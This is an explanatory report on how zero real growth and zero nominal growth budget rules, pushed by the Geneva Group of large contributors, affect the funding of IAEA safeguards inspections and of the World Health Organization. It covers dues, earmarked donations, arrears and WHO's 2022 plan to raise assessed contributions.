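# Zero real growth budgets and the funding of international verification

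## How international agencies are paid for, and what zero growth means

Zero real growth is a rule that an international organization's budget may rise each year by no more than expected inflation. In the 1980s the largest contributors to the United Nations system, working through an informal caucus called the Geneva Group, began to impose the rule on the system's agencies (Carlson and Tilemann 2026). It has applied to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, among others. The IAEA, which has 180 member states, helps countries use nuclear technology in medicine, farming and power generation. It also sends inspectors to check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. These inspections, and the measurements and analysis behind them, are called safeguards.

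The zero real growth rule is mostly harmless for an office with a steady amount of work, but other people decide how much work an inspectorate has. When a country builds a reactor or makes more fuel, the IAEA has more to check, whatever budget its members voted for that year.

### Where the money comes from

The dependable part of the IAEA's income is its regular budget. The governing bodies approve the total, and every member must pay a share, called its assessed contribution. The shares are set by a scale that follows the UN's, under which richer countries pay more. *IAEA Budget and U.S. Contributions* (Congressional Research Service, 2020) estimates that the United States, the largest payer, covers about 25% of the regular budget.

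After the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, every treaty member without nuclear weapons had to accept IAEA inspection, and most of those countries were poor. *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process*, by Mayhew and Kirsten, describes a 1971 deal among IAEA members under which developing countries would pay less than their full share of safeguards costs and the other members would make up the difference. Members later agreed to phase out this relief over periods of seven to 25 years. So for a long time, the rich states that wanted flat budgets were also paying more than their ordinary share of inspection costs.

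Agencies also receive voluntary payments on top of dues, called extrabudgetary contributions. A donor can let the agency spend the money on anything in its mandate, but most donors earmark it for a specific use. *Budgeting in organizations of the United Nations system* (Chernikov, al-Musawi and Seyoum, 2024), written for the UN system's oversight body, the Joint Inspection Unit, covers the whole system. Assessed contributions rose from $13.3 billion in 2011 to $13.8 billion in 2023, before adjusting for inflation. Earmarked contributions rose from $19.7 billion to $41.0 billion over the same period, and by 2023 made up about 61% of all revenue.

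The IAEA relies on donations less than that. Its proposed regular budget for 2024 and 2025 was about 57% of its expected funding. When the regular budget does not cover a planned activity, the IAEA lists the activity as "unfunded" and looks for a donor.

Donors may support research on safeguards technology and related training, but the regular budget must pay for the inspections themselves. By 2023 there were 23 national support programmes for such research and training. The trade newsletter WTTL, summarizing a report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes an IAEA policy against using extrabudgetary money for inspectors' salaries.

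Part of the reason is legal. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Financing IAEA Verification of the NPT* argues that the IAEA has to apply safeguards wherever a treaty agreement requires them, so members have to pay the dues that make this possible, while its other programmes depend on money being available. Trust is another reason, because a government would have good grounds to complain if a rival's donation paid the salary of an inspector at its nuclear sites.

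Nuclear security, the work of helping states guard material against theft, depends more on donations than safeguards do. In 2002 the IAEA considered compulsory funding for its expanded security work but settled on a voluntary fund. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) allocates €7.3 million from the regular budget to nuclear security in 2026, and the IAEA hopes to raise another €43.0 million from donors. For carrying out safeguards, the regular budget provides €150.1 million, and the agency hopes for €33.5 million in donations towards running costs.

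A legal duty to inspect does not determine how much to spend on inspections. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, the two recurring difficulties are deciding which safeguards are necessary and getting a budget increase approved once the agency thinks it needs more staff or equipment.

### Who decides

The IAEA plans its programme two years at a time, with a separate budget for each year. The Secretariat, the agency's permanent staff, begins by consulting its own departments and taking informal guidance from governments. The Director General, who heads the Secretariat, sends a draft to member states early in the year before the two-year period begins. Governments negotiate the draft in a working group, co-chaired by a developed and a developing country, and in the Programme and Budget Committee, which meets in early May. In June the Board of Governors, a body of 35 member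 states, recommends a budget. The General Conference, which includes all member states, normally approves it in September; if it doesn't, it returns the budget to the Board with recommendations. A year later, members review the second year's budget, usually to adjust it for inflation.

Mayhew and Kirsten report that the usual obstacle to agreement is the balance between promotional work (nuclear power, medical and farming uses, technical aid) and safeguards, safety and security. States therefore rarely consider a proposal for more inspectors on its own. Those that care more about radiotherapy will want to know how much promotional work will get.

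Decisions on the size of the budget need a two-thirds majority of members present and voting, in both the Board and the General Conference. The many small payers could in principle outvote the few large ones. In practice governments look for consensus, which favours those that want the smallest increase, because other states may accept a figure they think is too low. In its *EU Statement on Agenda item 5*, for example, the European Union supported the budget update for 2027 "in the spirit of consensus" but warned that repeated freezes could not go on without affecting the agency's work.

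Governing bodies decide on zero growth, real or nominal, one budget at a time. No treaty or statute requires it, and Chernikov and colleagues found that UN organizations have no fixed policy on the level of their budgets. Governing bodies mostly apply zero growth to assessed dues, so an agency's total budget can grow quickly while its regular budget stays flat.

### What "real" and "nominal" mean

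Each year the Secretariat works out a price adjustment, the percentage it would have to add to the budget to cover expected rises in salaries and prices. Under zero real growth, members grant the price adjustment and nothing else, so purchasing power stays the same. Under zero nominal growth the figure itself stays the same, and purchasing power falls with inflation. (Neither has anything to do with zero-base budgeting, a technique that the IAEA also uses, in which the Secretariat builds each budget up from scratch.)

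The IAEA's proposed budget for 2014 was €349.8 million. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *IAEA Budget* (2013) splits the rise over 2013 into a 1.4% price adjustment and a 0.3% real increase, which implies a 2013 budget of about €344 million. Of the roughly €6 million added, nearly €5 million would cover higher prices and about €1 million would be available to buy more than the year before.

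Zero real growth depends on how inflation is measured. The IAEA uses forecasts of euro area consumer prices from a European Central Bank survey. But 74% of its operational regular budget goes on staff, whose pay follows the UN common system and can rise at a different rate from consumer prices. If pay rises faster than the index, a budget with zero real growth on paper buys less inspection than it did the year before, and if pay rises more slowly, it buys more.

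Inflation forecasts can also be wrong. The Joint Inspection Unit (2024) reports that when inflation exceeds the forecast, the IAEA absorbs the difference during the year, since it has no inflation reserve, and corrects the error in a later budget. For example, it corrected the errors of 2020 and 2021 in its budget for 2024 and 2025. The correction returns the budget to its old path but does not repay what the agency went without in the meantime. It also works only if members accept the price adjustment that contains it, which they did not for 2026 and 2027.

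How much a freeze hurts an agency depends on inflation where it spends its money. The International Telecommunication Union in Geneva has charged its members the same 318,000 Swiss francs per unit of dues since 2006. Geneva prices rose only 10.1% between January 2006 and March 2024, so the unit still buys about 91% of what it used to. With inflation at 3% a year, it would buy only 59% after eighteen years. This arrangement is zero nominal growth, though the Union's reply to the inspectors also called it zero real growth.

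Exchange rates can also make a budget appear to fall when it has risen. Mayhew and Kirsten show the IAEA's operational regular budget rising from €383.5 million in 2021 to €390.2 million in 2022. In the dollar tables of the UN Chief Executives Board's *Budgetary and financial situation of the organizations of the United Nations system* (2024), the IAEA's budget falls from $438.9 million to $415.9 million over the same year. The dollar figure fell because the euro had weakened and the Board converts at the year-end rate, not because members had cut the budget. The IAEA avoids this problem by drawing up its estimates at a fixed rate of one euro to one dollar, and it bills members partly in each currency, because over 80% of its spending is in euros or tied to them. Comparisons of its budgets across years should therefore use euros.

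Zero real growth preserves whatever purchasing power a budget has in the base year. If members freeze a budget for two years while prices rise 3% a year, then return to zero real growth, purchasing power stays about 6% below its original level, though each later budget counts as "zero growth". A comparison shows this cut only if it starts before the freeze. The stated price year can also mislead. The IAEA treats "2026 prices" as identical to 2025 prices because members left out the price adjustment for 2026.

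### Coverage

Purchasing power is only half of what matters for an inspectorate. The other half is workload, the quantity it must verify, whether one counts that in material, sites or inspections. A short formula puts the two together:

coverage after *t* years = [(1 + *b*) / ((1 + *w*)(1 − *e*))]^*t*

Here *b* is the yearly real growth of the budget, *w* the yearly growth of the workload, and *e* the yearly efficiency gain at constant quality. Coverage is the work the agency can afford divided by the work it has, and it starts at 100% in the first year. A year later, the budget is (1 + *b*) times as large in real terms, each check costs (1 − *e*) times what it did, and there is (1 + *w*) times as much to check. These changes compound each year.

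*b* is zero under zero real growth and negative under zero nominal growth, since a frozen budget loses about 2.9% of its purchasing power each year at 3% inflation. The figures below are invented and all assume 3% inflation.

| Coverage after ten years | Workload steady | Workload grows 5% a year | Workload grows 5%, efficiency gain of 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero real growth | 100% | 61% | 75% |
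| Zero nominal growth | 74% | 46% | 56% |

To stay at 100% with the workload growing 5% a year, the agency would need an efficiency gain of about 4.8% every year under zero real growth, and about 7.5% under zero nominal growth. The IAEA identified €4.4 million of efficiencies for 2026 and 2027 together, which is half a percent of the regular budget for those two years. That probably understates the true gain, since a list of savings leaves out gains such as an analyst processing more samples in a day, but it is still far below 4.8% a year.

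Most of the disagreement about flat budgets is about *e* and *w*. A government that thinks an agency is wasteful will expect a high *e*, and it has a point, because an organization that gets more money whenever it has more work has little reason to look for savings. But the condition "at constant quality" is hard to check. Visiting a plant four times a year instead of twelve costs less, but it counts as efficiency only if four visits would catch what twelve would have caught. Otherwise it is a loss of coverage.

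Growth in tonnes of material can overstate the workload, *w*, because a plant that doubles its output may need much less than double the inspection. A figure of 100% means only that coverage is as good as in the first year, when it may have been too little or more than enough.

### Voting small, earmarking and withholding

A government that wants to limit an agency can vote for a small budget, earmark its gifts, or withhold its dues. These methods work quite differently, though people often confuse them.

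Governments pursue zero real growth by voting on the budget. The vote is lawful and open, and takes place months before the agency spends anything. It holds down every member's dues, not only those of the state that asked for it. A government can vote this way every year and still pay its dues in full and on time. If verification coverage then falls, no member has defaulted, so the agency has no unpaid dues to collect.

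Earmarked contributions give an agency more money but less discretion over how to spend it. In reply to Chernikov and colleagues, one budget committee chair called the growth of voluntary funding a "double-edged sword" because it involves donors in the work but can also fragment an organization's aims. A state that keeps dues flat and offers voluntary contributions instead gains some of the governing bodies' control over what the agency does. At the IAEA, such contributions can pay for better equipment for inspectors but not for more inspectors. In *What Price Nuclear Governance?*, Findlay judged that the agency had too little funding for its core functions and that its growing reliance on voluntary contributions was a problem.

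Withholding means failing or refusing to pay dues that a state already owes, which leaves an agency with less cash than its approved budget. At the end of 2021 members owed the IAEA €95.1 million, of which €81.2 million was for the regular budget. In 2023 members agreed to a larger budget to offset part of that period's high inflation, but the agency nearly ran out of cash the same year. World Nuclear News' *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns* reported that the Director General, Rafael Grossi, said he did not know whether he could pay salaries a month later.

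An agency has some remedies when members withhold their dues. An IAEA member more than two years behind can lose its vote. The International Telecommunication Union and the Universal Postal Union charge interest on late payments, which Chernikov and colleagues think helps explain how well those two collect their dues. Arrears also remain a debt, so an agency can recover when members pay. The IAEA's cash position was sound again in 2024, after members had paid up. These remedies do not apply to a state that votes for a small budget and pays on time, because it owes nothing.

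## The Geneva Group and the rule of flat budgets

The governments that voted for small budgets and paid on time usually settled their position beforehand in the Geneva Group. The United States and the United Kingdom founded the group in 1964 and still co-chair it. They wanted to influence agency budgets early, because a government could change very little by the time a budget came up for a vote.

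### Why the large payers organized

In the early 1960s, Harlan Cleveland, the US Assistant Secretary of State for international organizations, complained to other American officials that the delegates to each agency tended to believe in its work, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary Minutes of Meeting of the Interdepartmental Committee of Under Secretaries*. At the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) they were ministers of agriculture, who naturally concluded that agriculture mattered most, and none of them thought like a finance ministry. The FAO's budget had gone up 40%, and Washington could do nothing about it because work on that budget had started two years earlier. The British Treasury said it could not afford any more for the agencies, but nobody had worked out how to impose a ceiling, so British delegates kept accepting the increases.

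Cleveland also thought that agencies carried on from year to year without anyone asking whether they should be doing the work. One of his examples, given years before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, was the IAEA. Its founders had assumed that uranium would be scarce and that commercial nuclear power would arrive soon. He said both assumptions were wrong, "but we still have the agency".

The UN kept admitting new states, and by 1963 it had 113 members. Most of the newcomers were poor and paid small dues, but each had the same vote as the United States. The founders of the Geneva Group wanted agencies to use their money well and wanted to slow the rise in their own dues.

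Budgets kept growing in the Group's early years. By the United Nations' count, the regular budgets of the nine specialized agencies and the IAEA rose by a little over 9% from 1969 to 1970, before adjusting for inflation, and the estimates for 1971 were another 6.6% higher. American officials were wary of looking like a bloc. Cleveland had warned against setting up "a kind of NATO caucus in the UN". The U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State* (1970) instructed the US mission in New York to press the Secretary-General about the growth of the UN's own budget. The mission was to tell other delegations what it was doing in the hope that they would do the same, but the department preferred separate approaches to a joint one.

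### Who belongs

A state must pay more than 1% of the UN regular budget to become a full member of the Geneva Group. *U.S. Participation in Five Affiliated International Organizations* (1997), a report by the US Congress's audit arm, the General Accounting Office (now the Government Accountability Office), put the membership at 14. It did not name the members, so the exact list is uncertain for 1998, when the Group's position on safeguards funding mattered a good deal. UN Geneva's *Director-General Meets with Geneva Group* (2011) also gives 14. A later photo caption from the US mission, *U.S. and UK Host Geneva Group Consultative Level Meetings*, refers to all 18 members attending, and a more recent count is 17.

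China is now the second-largest payer, and its share of the UN regular budget has risen from 5.2% in 2013–2015 to 20% today, but it appears to be outside the Group. The evidence on membership is indirect. *Budget Battles at the UN* (Datt 2025), a study for the advocacy group International Service for Human Rights, draws on interviews with diplomats on the Fifth Committee, where all UN members negotiate the UN's budget. It reports that the largest contributors there, except China, form a loose grouping called the Like-Minded States. This grouping is separate from the Geneva Group, though many governments are in both. China negotiates the regular budget alongside the Group of 77, a caucus of 134 developing countries, so it would be on both sides of the negotiations if it also joined the large contributors.

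China now pays about a fifth of the UN's dues but takes no part in the main payers' caucus. Its interests also differ from those of the other large payers. In congressional testimony, Schaefer (2026) put US payments to the UN system in 2024 at $3.2 billion in assessed contributions and $11 billion in voluntary ones, and China's at $2.2 billion and $265 million. Flat dues would save China money but leave more of the agencies' work to voluntary donors, and China gives little in voluntary contributions.

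### How the Group works

The Group meets at several levels. Experts in the national missions draft common positions, and directors from the capitals hold what the Group calls consultative meetings. Agency heads come to answer questions. In 2011, the head of the UN's Geneva office discussed that office's budget and the plan to renovate its headquarters. The Group also meets in cities where other agencies are based. The calendar of UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency in Paris, lists a *Geneva Group Meeting* (2026) in February and a *Consultation meeting of the Geneva Group* (2026) in May.

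GAO's *Delaying U.S. Payments To International Organizations May Not Be The Best Means* (1983) gives the fullest public account of the Group's methods, based on interviews with members and memoranda of its meetings. Members tried to present a common position to each secretariat while it was still planning its programme. They asked secretariats to cut low-priority items, set clear priorities, evaluate programmes better and, where possible, absorb part of the cost of inflation and exchange-rate changes.

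Influencing a budget early matters because the secretariat's proposal tends to become the ceiling. Datt's interviewees said that UN committees rarely approve more than the Secretary-General requests, since delegates find a higher figure hard to justify. If the large payers can persuade a secretariat to propose zero growth, they have won most of the argument before negotiations open.

The Geneva Group's 17 members cannot defeat a budget on their own in the IAEA's General Conference, where a budget needs a two-thirds majority. If all 180 member states voted, it would take 61 votes to defeat one. The Board of Governors has only 35 seats, so 12 votes are enough to block a budget there, and several of the Group's larger members sit on the Board year after year.

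Where governments look for consensus, a few states can hold up a budget by refusing to join, without needing even 12 votes. The majority then has to choose between a smaller increase and a vote. It can win the vote, but the budget will depend on money from the states that lost, so the majority has a reason to settle. Any state can block consensus, though. Datt found that China and Russia do so in the Fifth Committee to hold down spending on human rights.

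Keeping the payers together can weaken their message. In a 2007 cable published by WikiLeaks, US diplomats in New York complained that a draft letter on the UN budget had lost most of its content on the budget. Officials from the Group's two co-chairs, the US and the UK, had edited it to attract as many members as possible. The US and UK missions preferred a stronger text with fewer signatures, so they agreed to recommend restoring the deleted parts and taking the letter to the larger donors, such as Japan, Germany and France.

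Such glimpses are rare because the Group works in private. UNESCO's calendar lists a room and time for each 2026 meeting but no papers. Outsiders can see an agency's adopted budget and sometimes a national statement, but usually not who proposed a ceiling, which members thought it too low, or why they accepted it. A rich state that accepts a flat budget may want one, or may only be going along with the rest of the Group.

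### From zero real growth to zero nominal growth

In the 1980s the Group's common position was zero real growth, but American policy was already stricter. GAO's *U.S. Participation in U.N. Program Budgets* (1984) describes US policy from 1981 on as zero net growth in programmes together with "significant absorption" of unavoidable cost increases. This policy fell somewhere between zero real and zero nominal growth.

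The difference was large when prices were rising by more than 10% a year in parts of Europe. GAO's 1983 report compared budget growth with American votes:

| Organization and budget period | Total increase | Programme growth | US vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN, 1982–83 | 14.7% | 0.0% | No |
| FAO, 1982–83 | 30.4% | 5.8% | No |
| UNESCO, 1981–83 | 28.0% | 6.0% | No |
| International Labour Organization, 1982–83 | 9.5% | 4.7% | Abstained |
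| World Health Organization, 1982–83 | 10.0% | 2.25% | Yes |
| IAEA, 1983 | 10.5% | 1.2% | Yes |

The United States did not yet apply the rule mechanically. It voted against a UN budget with no programme growth, presumably because the total still rose by almost 15%. It voted for the maritime agency's budget but abstained on the labour budget, which had the same 4.7% programme growth. The three budgets it opposed still passed because developing countries had enough votes.

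Starting in 1981, the United States also pushed its dues for 12 organizations back towards the last quarter of each year, which produced a one-time saving of more than $400 million and was meant to show displeasure at growing budgets. The International Labour Organization (ILO) had to borrow $8 million from commercial banks in November 1981. But GAO could not find any programme that had changed as a result. Secretariats felt obliged to all their members to carry out the approved programme, so they drew down reserves and borrowed, and members bore some of the cost through higher dues.

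Other members of the Geneva Group were angry. They said that paying late broke a legal obligation and raised costs for those who paid on time. They also objected that it affected well-run and badly run agencies alike, and that Washington had not consulted them. They agreed that budgets should be tight, but thought members should make that case when discussing the programme. GAO concluded that the policy's worst effect was the damage to the Group itself, which it called the one major mechanism for restraining budget growth.

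The Group's own method seems to have worked better, since a secretariat could borrow to cover a late payment but not to make up for a smaller programme. According to GAO, active American promotion of the zero-growth policy contributed to lower programme growth in the 1984–85 budgets of most UN agencies.

Congress then tried to change the voting rules. The Kassebaum-Solomon amendment of 1985, named after Senator Nancy Kassebaum and Representative Gerald Solomon, was to cut the American share of assessed budgets from 25% to 20% unless the organizations gave members votes on budget matters in proportion to what they paid. It covered the specialized agencies as well as the UN, and in 1986 GAO sent staff to the World Health Organization (WHO) and the International Civil Aviation Organization to estimate the damage. The organizations did not adopt weighted voting. In December 1986 the General Assembly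 instead undertook that the Fifth Committee would try to decide by consensus, which was of considerable value to large contributors.

The consensus has since weakened at the UN itself. Datt reports that 2006 was the last year in which the Fifth Committee adopted a regular budget in its main session without a vote.

During the 1990s the Group's position moved to zero nominal growth. The Group does not publish its agreed positions, so the change is easier to follow in American politics. According to GAO's 1997 report, Congress doubted the value of belonging to several agencies, and in May 1996 the State Department made "budgetary restraint" one of its tests for staying in them.

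By the end of the decade the United States owed the UN so much that it risked losing its vote in the General Assembly. In 1999 Congress responded with a deal between Senators Jesse Helms and Joseph Biden that released the arrears in stages as the UN met American conditions. The Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026) credits the deal with, among other things, lowering the American share of the UN regular budget, which is now 22%. The last stage also required three specialized agencies, WHO, the ILO and the FAO, to hold their 2000–2001 budgets to zero nominal growth. This made a negotiating position a condition for paying old debts, mixing two methods that the Group had wanted to keep apart in 1982.

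As of 30 April 2026, the United States owed $2.04 billion in assessments for the UN regular budget, 73% of the total owed by all members. It has also withdrawn from more than 30 UN bodies. At least a fifth of the ILO's 2026 budget is going unpaid, mainly because of American withholding, according to Geneva Solutions. In December 2025, with cash short, the General Assembly cut the UN's regular budget for 2026 by $270 million to $3.45 billion. Yeo (2026) told Congress that this was the largest reduction ever.

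The UK, the other co-chair, has taken a softer line. In a January debate in the House of Lords, recorded in Hansard's *United States* (2026), a British minister said that the UK did not want to be seen as a defender of the status quo, and that decisions about money were speeding up changes it had long argued for.

### The case for flat budgets

Large payers most often argue that countries can vote for spending that others mostly pay for. The smallest contributors pay 0.001% of the UN regular budget and the United States pays 22%. If the General Assembly adds $100 million to the budget, the smallest payers owe $1,000 each and the United States owes $22 million. In 1983 GAO thought many developing countries were "not overly concerned" with the cost of growth for this reason. U.S. State Department officials had complained of an "inherent distortion" in multilateral bodies, because one vote per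 country hides how much each one contributes. A budget ceiling agreed by the large payers roughly corrects for this mismatch between votes and contributions.

A flat budget is also supposed to force choices. Cleveland's complaint that nobody asks whether an agency should still be doing something is well founded, because each programme has supporters among the members and a growing budget lets them all keep their programmes. When the total is fixed, a new programme has to displace an old one. The main contributors had reason to doubt that secretariats would make such choices unprompted. In 1984 GAO found that the budget documents of the FAO and UNESCO did not clearly state who would use a programme's output or what results to expect.

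The last argument is that finance ministries cutting domestic departments do not want to explain why an agency in Rome or Vienna is growing. The American deferral of 1981 began partly as a way to reduce the federal budget.

Another attraction of a growth ceiling, which diplomats mention less, is probably that it is easy to check. The State Department inspector general's *Review of the Bureau of International Organization Affairs' Efforts* (2026) looked at how American officials pursued UN reform from 2017 to 2025. The bureau oversaw management policy at 56 organizations. Its work on limiting budget growth generally met the department's standards, but it had no consistent way of tracking its work on governance and accountability and relied on what individual employees knew. Checking 56 organizations against a single percentage is much less work than judging whether each one is well run.

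### The case against

Developing countries and secretariats answer that the dues are already fair, because the scale follows ability to pay. The United States pays less than the formula would assign it, because members capped its share. They argue that a small state that votes for a larger health or farming programme is using the vote the treaty gave it, and that the majority's budget is as legitimate as any other.

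They also disagree about what the money is for. China and a group of developing states said in December 2025 that the UN's current reform drive "is not simply about cutting budget or downsizing staff" and should put development first. A flat budget most hurts the countries that receive an agency's services, which had no part in setting the ceiling. The payers don't always follow their own rule. While pressing for austerity in the early 1980s, the United States proposed new trade and investment work for the 1983 budget of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. State Department officials told GAO that agencies should pay for such work by moving money from elsewhere.

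The accountability argument supports giving payers a strong say, but it does not obviously support one growth figure for every agency. Group members objected to the American deferral in 1982 partly because it failed to distinguish good managers from poor ones. A uniform ceiling has the same fault, though the United States was still defending a uniform rule in 1998. A ceiling also does not necessarily improve management, which can require spending on staff such as investigators. In 2007 a UN task force found ten schemes to defraud the organization, involving more than $600 million in contracts. The inspector general attributed later improvements in UN purchasing to specific reforms between 2008 and 2020, including stronger investigators and an independent system for protesting bids.

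The objection to zero growth most relevant to inspection is that new work can arrive from outside the budget process. Datt describes this problem at the UN's human rights office, which gets just under 7% of the UN regular budget. The Human Rights Council, a separate body of states, gives the office new mandates at every session and rarely ends old ones. Under zero growth, the money for them has to come from elsewhere in the UN. The office's recent modest increases came from savings such as the closure of some political missions, and a former official said that otherwise the office usually cuts its other work. The UN is large enough to have missions to close, but the IAEA would have to look for savings within safeguards or in the promotional work that its developing members joined for.

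## The World Health Organization: flat dues and the growth of earmarked money

The UN made room for new work under a flat budget partly by closing missions, while the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency in Geneva, mostly turned to donors. WHO's member states meet each May in the World Health Assembly and approve a budget every two years. Their dues supplied about three-quarters of WHO's revenue in the 1970s but about an eighth by 2020–21, when donors had chosen the purpose of most of the rest.

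### Two freezes

People's Health Movement (2018), a network of health activists, dates the first freeze to 1980. Under pressure from donors led by the United States, the Assembly voted to hold dues constant in real dollar terms, starting with the 1982–83 budget. The rule was loose at first, since WHO's programme still grew by 2.25% in those two years.

The Assembly moved to zero nominal growth in 1993, according to both the People's Health Movement and *Flexibly funding WHO?* (Iwunna, Kennedy and Harmer, 2023). The matter was evidently still unsettled in January 1999, when WHO's Executive Board asked what difference it made whether growth was zero in real or in nominal terms. WHO's accounts show a regular budget of $842,654,000 for both 1998–99 and 2000–2001. The US Congress had made that budget for 2000–2001 a condition for paying old debts.

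Even before that, WHO had lost purchasing power. WHO's *Proposed budget 2000-2001* (1999), the Secretariat's answer to the Board, put the loss over twelve years at 21% relative to true zero real growth, because members had allowed too little for inflation and a weak dollar. Posts paid from the regular budget fell by 9% in ten years, from 2,889 to 2,617. The 21% is probably too high, because it adds up shortfalls against the Secretariat's own cost forecasts. The same paper shows a much smaller gap over ten years, with the regular budget rising 29% and the cost of senior professional staff rising 31%.

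Dues rose little after 2001. WHO's *Seventieth World Health Assembly update, 24 May* (2017) announced a 3% rise, worth $28 million, for 2018–19. Dues for 2022–23 were $956.9 million, about 14% more than the regular budget of 2000–2001. If prices rose 2% a year in between, the 2022–23 dues bought about a quarter less than the 2000–2001 budget.

### The falling share

In the series below, the 1971 figure comes from *Strengthening the COVID-19 pandemic response, global leadership, and international cooperation*, the 1990 and 2016–17 figures from *The financial sustainability of the World Health Organization*, and the 2010–11 and 2020–21 figures from Iwunna and colleagues. The last figure is WHO's own.

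| Period | Dues as a share of WHO's funding |
|---|---|
| 1971 | 62% |
| 1990 | 46% |
| 2010–11 | 25% |
| 2016–17 | 21% |
| 2020–21 | 12% |
| 2022–23 | 13% |

These sources don't all divide dues by the same total, so small differences between their figures mean little. Iwunna and colleagues put the share at three-quarters for the 1970s, well above the 62% for 1971. For 2020–21, WHO usually gives 16% because it divides dues by the $5.8 billion budget that the Assembly approved, while Iwunna and colleagues divide by the $8.0 billion that WHO eventually received, much of it for COVID-19. On any of these measures, the dues' share fell, and gifts overtook dues by the early 1990s.

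### How control passes to donors

Members can give WHO new tasks without paying for them. Between 2017 and 2021 its governing bodies adopted 396 resolutions and decisions with an estimated cost of $12.3 billion, according to WHO's *Rationale for an increase in assessed contributions* (2022). Some of that cost overlaps with the ordinary budget, but no member's dues rose to cover the rest, so the Secretariat had to look for donors.

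Donors paid for the parts of WHO's work they wanted. National rules oblige many government aid agencies to tie their money to their own country's priorities. By 1994 donors preferred to set up separate programmes inside WHO, with seats for themselves on the management committees, according to *Strengthening the WHO in the pandemic era*. Because dues were capped and gifts were not, these programmes could grow while the Assembly's own money could not.

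Dues are flexible, so in principle the Secretariat can use them to fill gaps that donors leave, but in practice most of the money goes to maintaining the organization that carries out the donors' projects. WHO told its Board before the 2026–27 budget that salaries and corporate functions usually tie up flexible funds, and that the remainder is already used to keep neglected areas at a minimum level.

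An earmarked programme can also increase the need for dues later. Over three decades, the Global Polio Eradication Initiative, a partnership that pays for much of WHO's polio work, built networks that countries in Africa and Asia came to use for other vaccines and for detecting outbreaks. When the initiative began to withdraw from many of these countries, WHO needed $322 million for 2022–23 to take over the work and had none of that money when the period began. It used flexible money, which was then not available for other areas.

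Managing the gifts also takes staff time. The part of the programme on access to essential health services drew on 191 separate contributions. An initial study estimated that WHO produced about 6,000 donor reports every two years for gifts to its base budget, which covers its core work but not emergency appeals or polio eradication.

### Measuring the mismatch

The 2020–21 budget was 99% funded in total. WHO also compared money with planned costs separately for each area of work and each office:

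| Share of the 2020–21 budget that WHO had money for | Africa | Headquarters | All offices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to essential health services | 105% | 192% | 131% |
| Preparing countries for health emergencies | 77% | 85% | 73% |
| Reducing risk factors for disease | 20% | 93% | 64% |
| Healthy cities, schools and workplaces | 18% | 88% | 47% |
| All work | 84% | 125% | 99% |

Adding up only the shortfalls, at the lowest level of the budget, gives a gap of $615 million, more than half of it in country offices. The Secretariat produced this figure while arguing for higher dues, and the method treats every planned cost as a need and assumes that no surplus can be moved to cover a shortfall. Still, the Assembly had approved the budget these plans were for, and funding did not match the plans. Preparing countries for emergencies was among the worst-funded work, even in the middle of a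 pandemic. The extra pandemic money went mainly to emergency operations and polio, and none of it went to the base budget.

A 2008 study in *The Lancet* by David Stuckler and colleagues compared WHO's spending with the burden of disease. A blog post, *Be careful interpreting what you read* (2008), reports the main result. In 2006–07 infectious diseases received 87% of the funds, non-communicable diseases such as cancer and heart disease 12%, and injuries 1%. In the Western Pacific, infectious diseases received 86% of the money but caused 14% of the deaths. The skew toward infectious diseases was stronger in extrabudgetary money than in the regular budget.

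The blogger thought the headline on these results was misleading, and there are reasons for caution. Deaths are a poor guide to where an international agency is most useful, because infections cross borders and many are cheap to prevent. The regular budget, which the Assembly controlled, was also skewed in the same direction, so the Assembly partly shared the donors' priorities.

### Raising the dues

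In January 2021 the Board set up a working group on financing, open to all members and chaired by Björn Kümmel of Germany. An independent panel on the pandemic wanted dues to cover 67% of the base budget, and two oversight committees thought the share should be as high as possible, up to 100%. The working group proposed 50%. Contributors were still reluctant. Loyce Pace, a US health official, told Devex that the US government wanted to understand WHO's efficiency and decision-making better before considering an increase.

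The Assembly adopted the plan on 24 May 2022, as PAHO's *World Health Assembly agrees historic decision to sustainably finance WHO* (2022) reported. Dues are to reach half of the base budget by 2030–31 at the latest. WHO's schedule is as follows:

| Period | Total dues, $ million | Increase | Share of the 2022–23 base budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 956.9 | – | 22% |
| 2024–25 | 1,148.3 | 20% | 26% |
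| 2026–27 | 1,377.9 | 20% | 32% |
| 2028–29 | 1,722.4 | 25% | 39% |
| 2030–31 | 2,182.0 | 27% | 50% |

Members approved the first increase in 2023 and the second in May 2025 (WHO, 2025). They have yet to approve the last two, which make up about two-thirds of the planned rise.

The target is also less generous than "half the budget" suggests, because WHO fixed it at $2,182 million regardless of later budgets or prices. If inflation ran at 3% a year, that sum would buy about as much in 2030 as 39% of the base budget did in 2022–23.

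In return, the payers wanted reform. Each increase depends on the Secretariat's progress with a plan to improve budget governance, transparency and accountability, and a task group of member states took over from Kümmel's group to follow up on the plan. Health Policy Watch noted that the 2022 package also contained proposals to make WHO more efficient. Some of the new money was to pay for meeting these demands. The Secretariat first wanted to increase the 2026–27 budget by $356 million, including $100 million for accountability functions.

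Some members wanted the Assembly to decide in advance what dues would pay for, as it had in WHO's early years. The Secretariat objected that this would amount to earmarking the dues, and that they would mostly go to administration and leadership while donors paid for the programme. That had largely happened already, but tying the dues to fixed purposes would have made it harder to reverse.

### The American departure

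President Trump ordered the United States out of WHO on 20 January 2025, and his administration declared the withdrawal complete a year later. The United States had paid 22% of all dues, the maximum share, according to KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* (2026). It gave far more in voluntary contributions. Of the $1.284 billion Health Policy Watch reports for 2022–23, about $219 million was dues.

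WHO calculated the 2026 dues using what it called a "78% model", in which no other country covers the American share. Health Policy Watch's *China's 2026 WHO Fee Could Match US Levels Today* reported a total of $537 million for the year, compared with $693 million with the United States. Over two years, the total is about $1,075 million, 6% less than WHO billed for 2024–25, even after a 20% increase. If the model stays in place, the completed plan would bring in about $1,700 million, or 39% of the 2022–23 base budget, before inflation.

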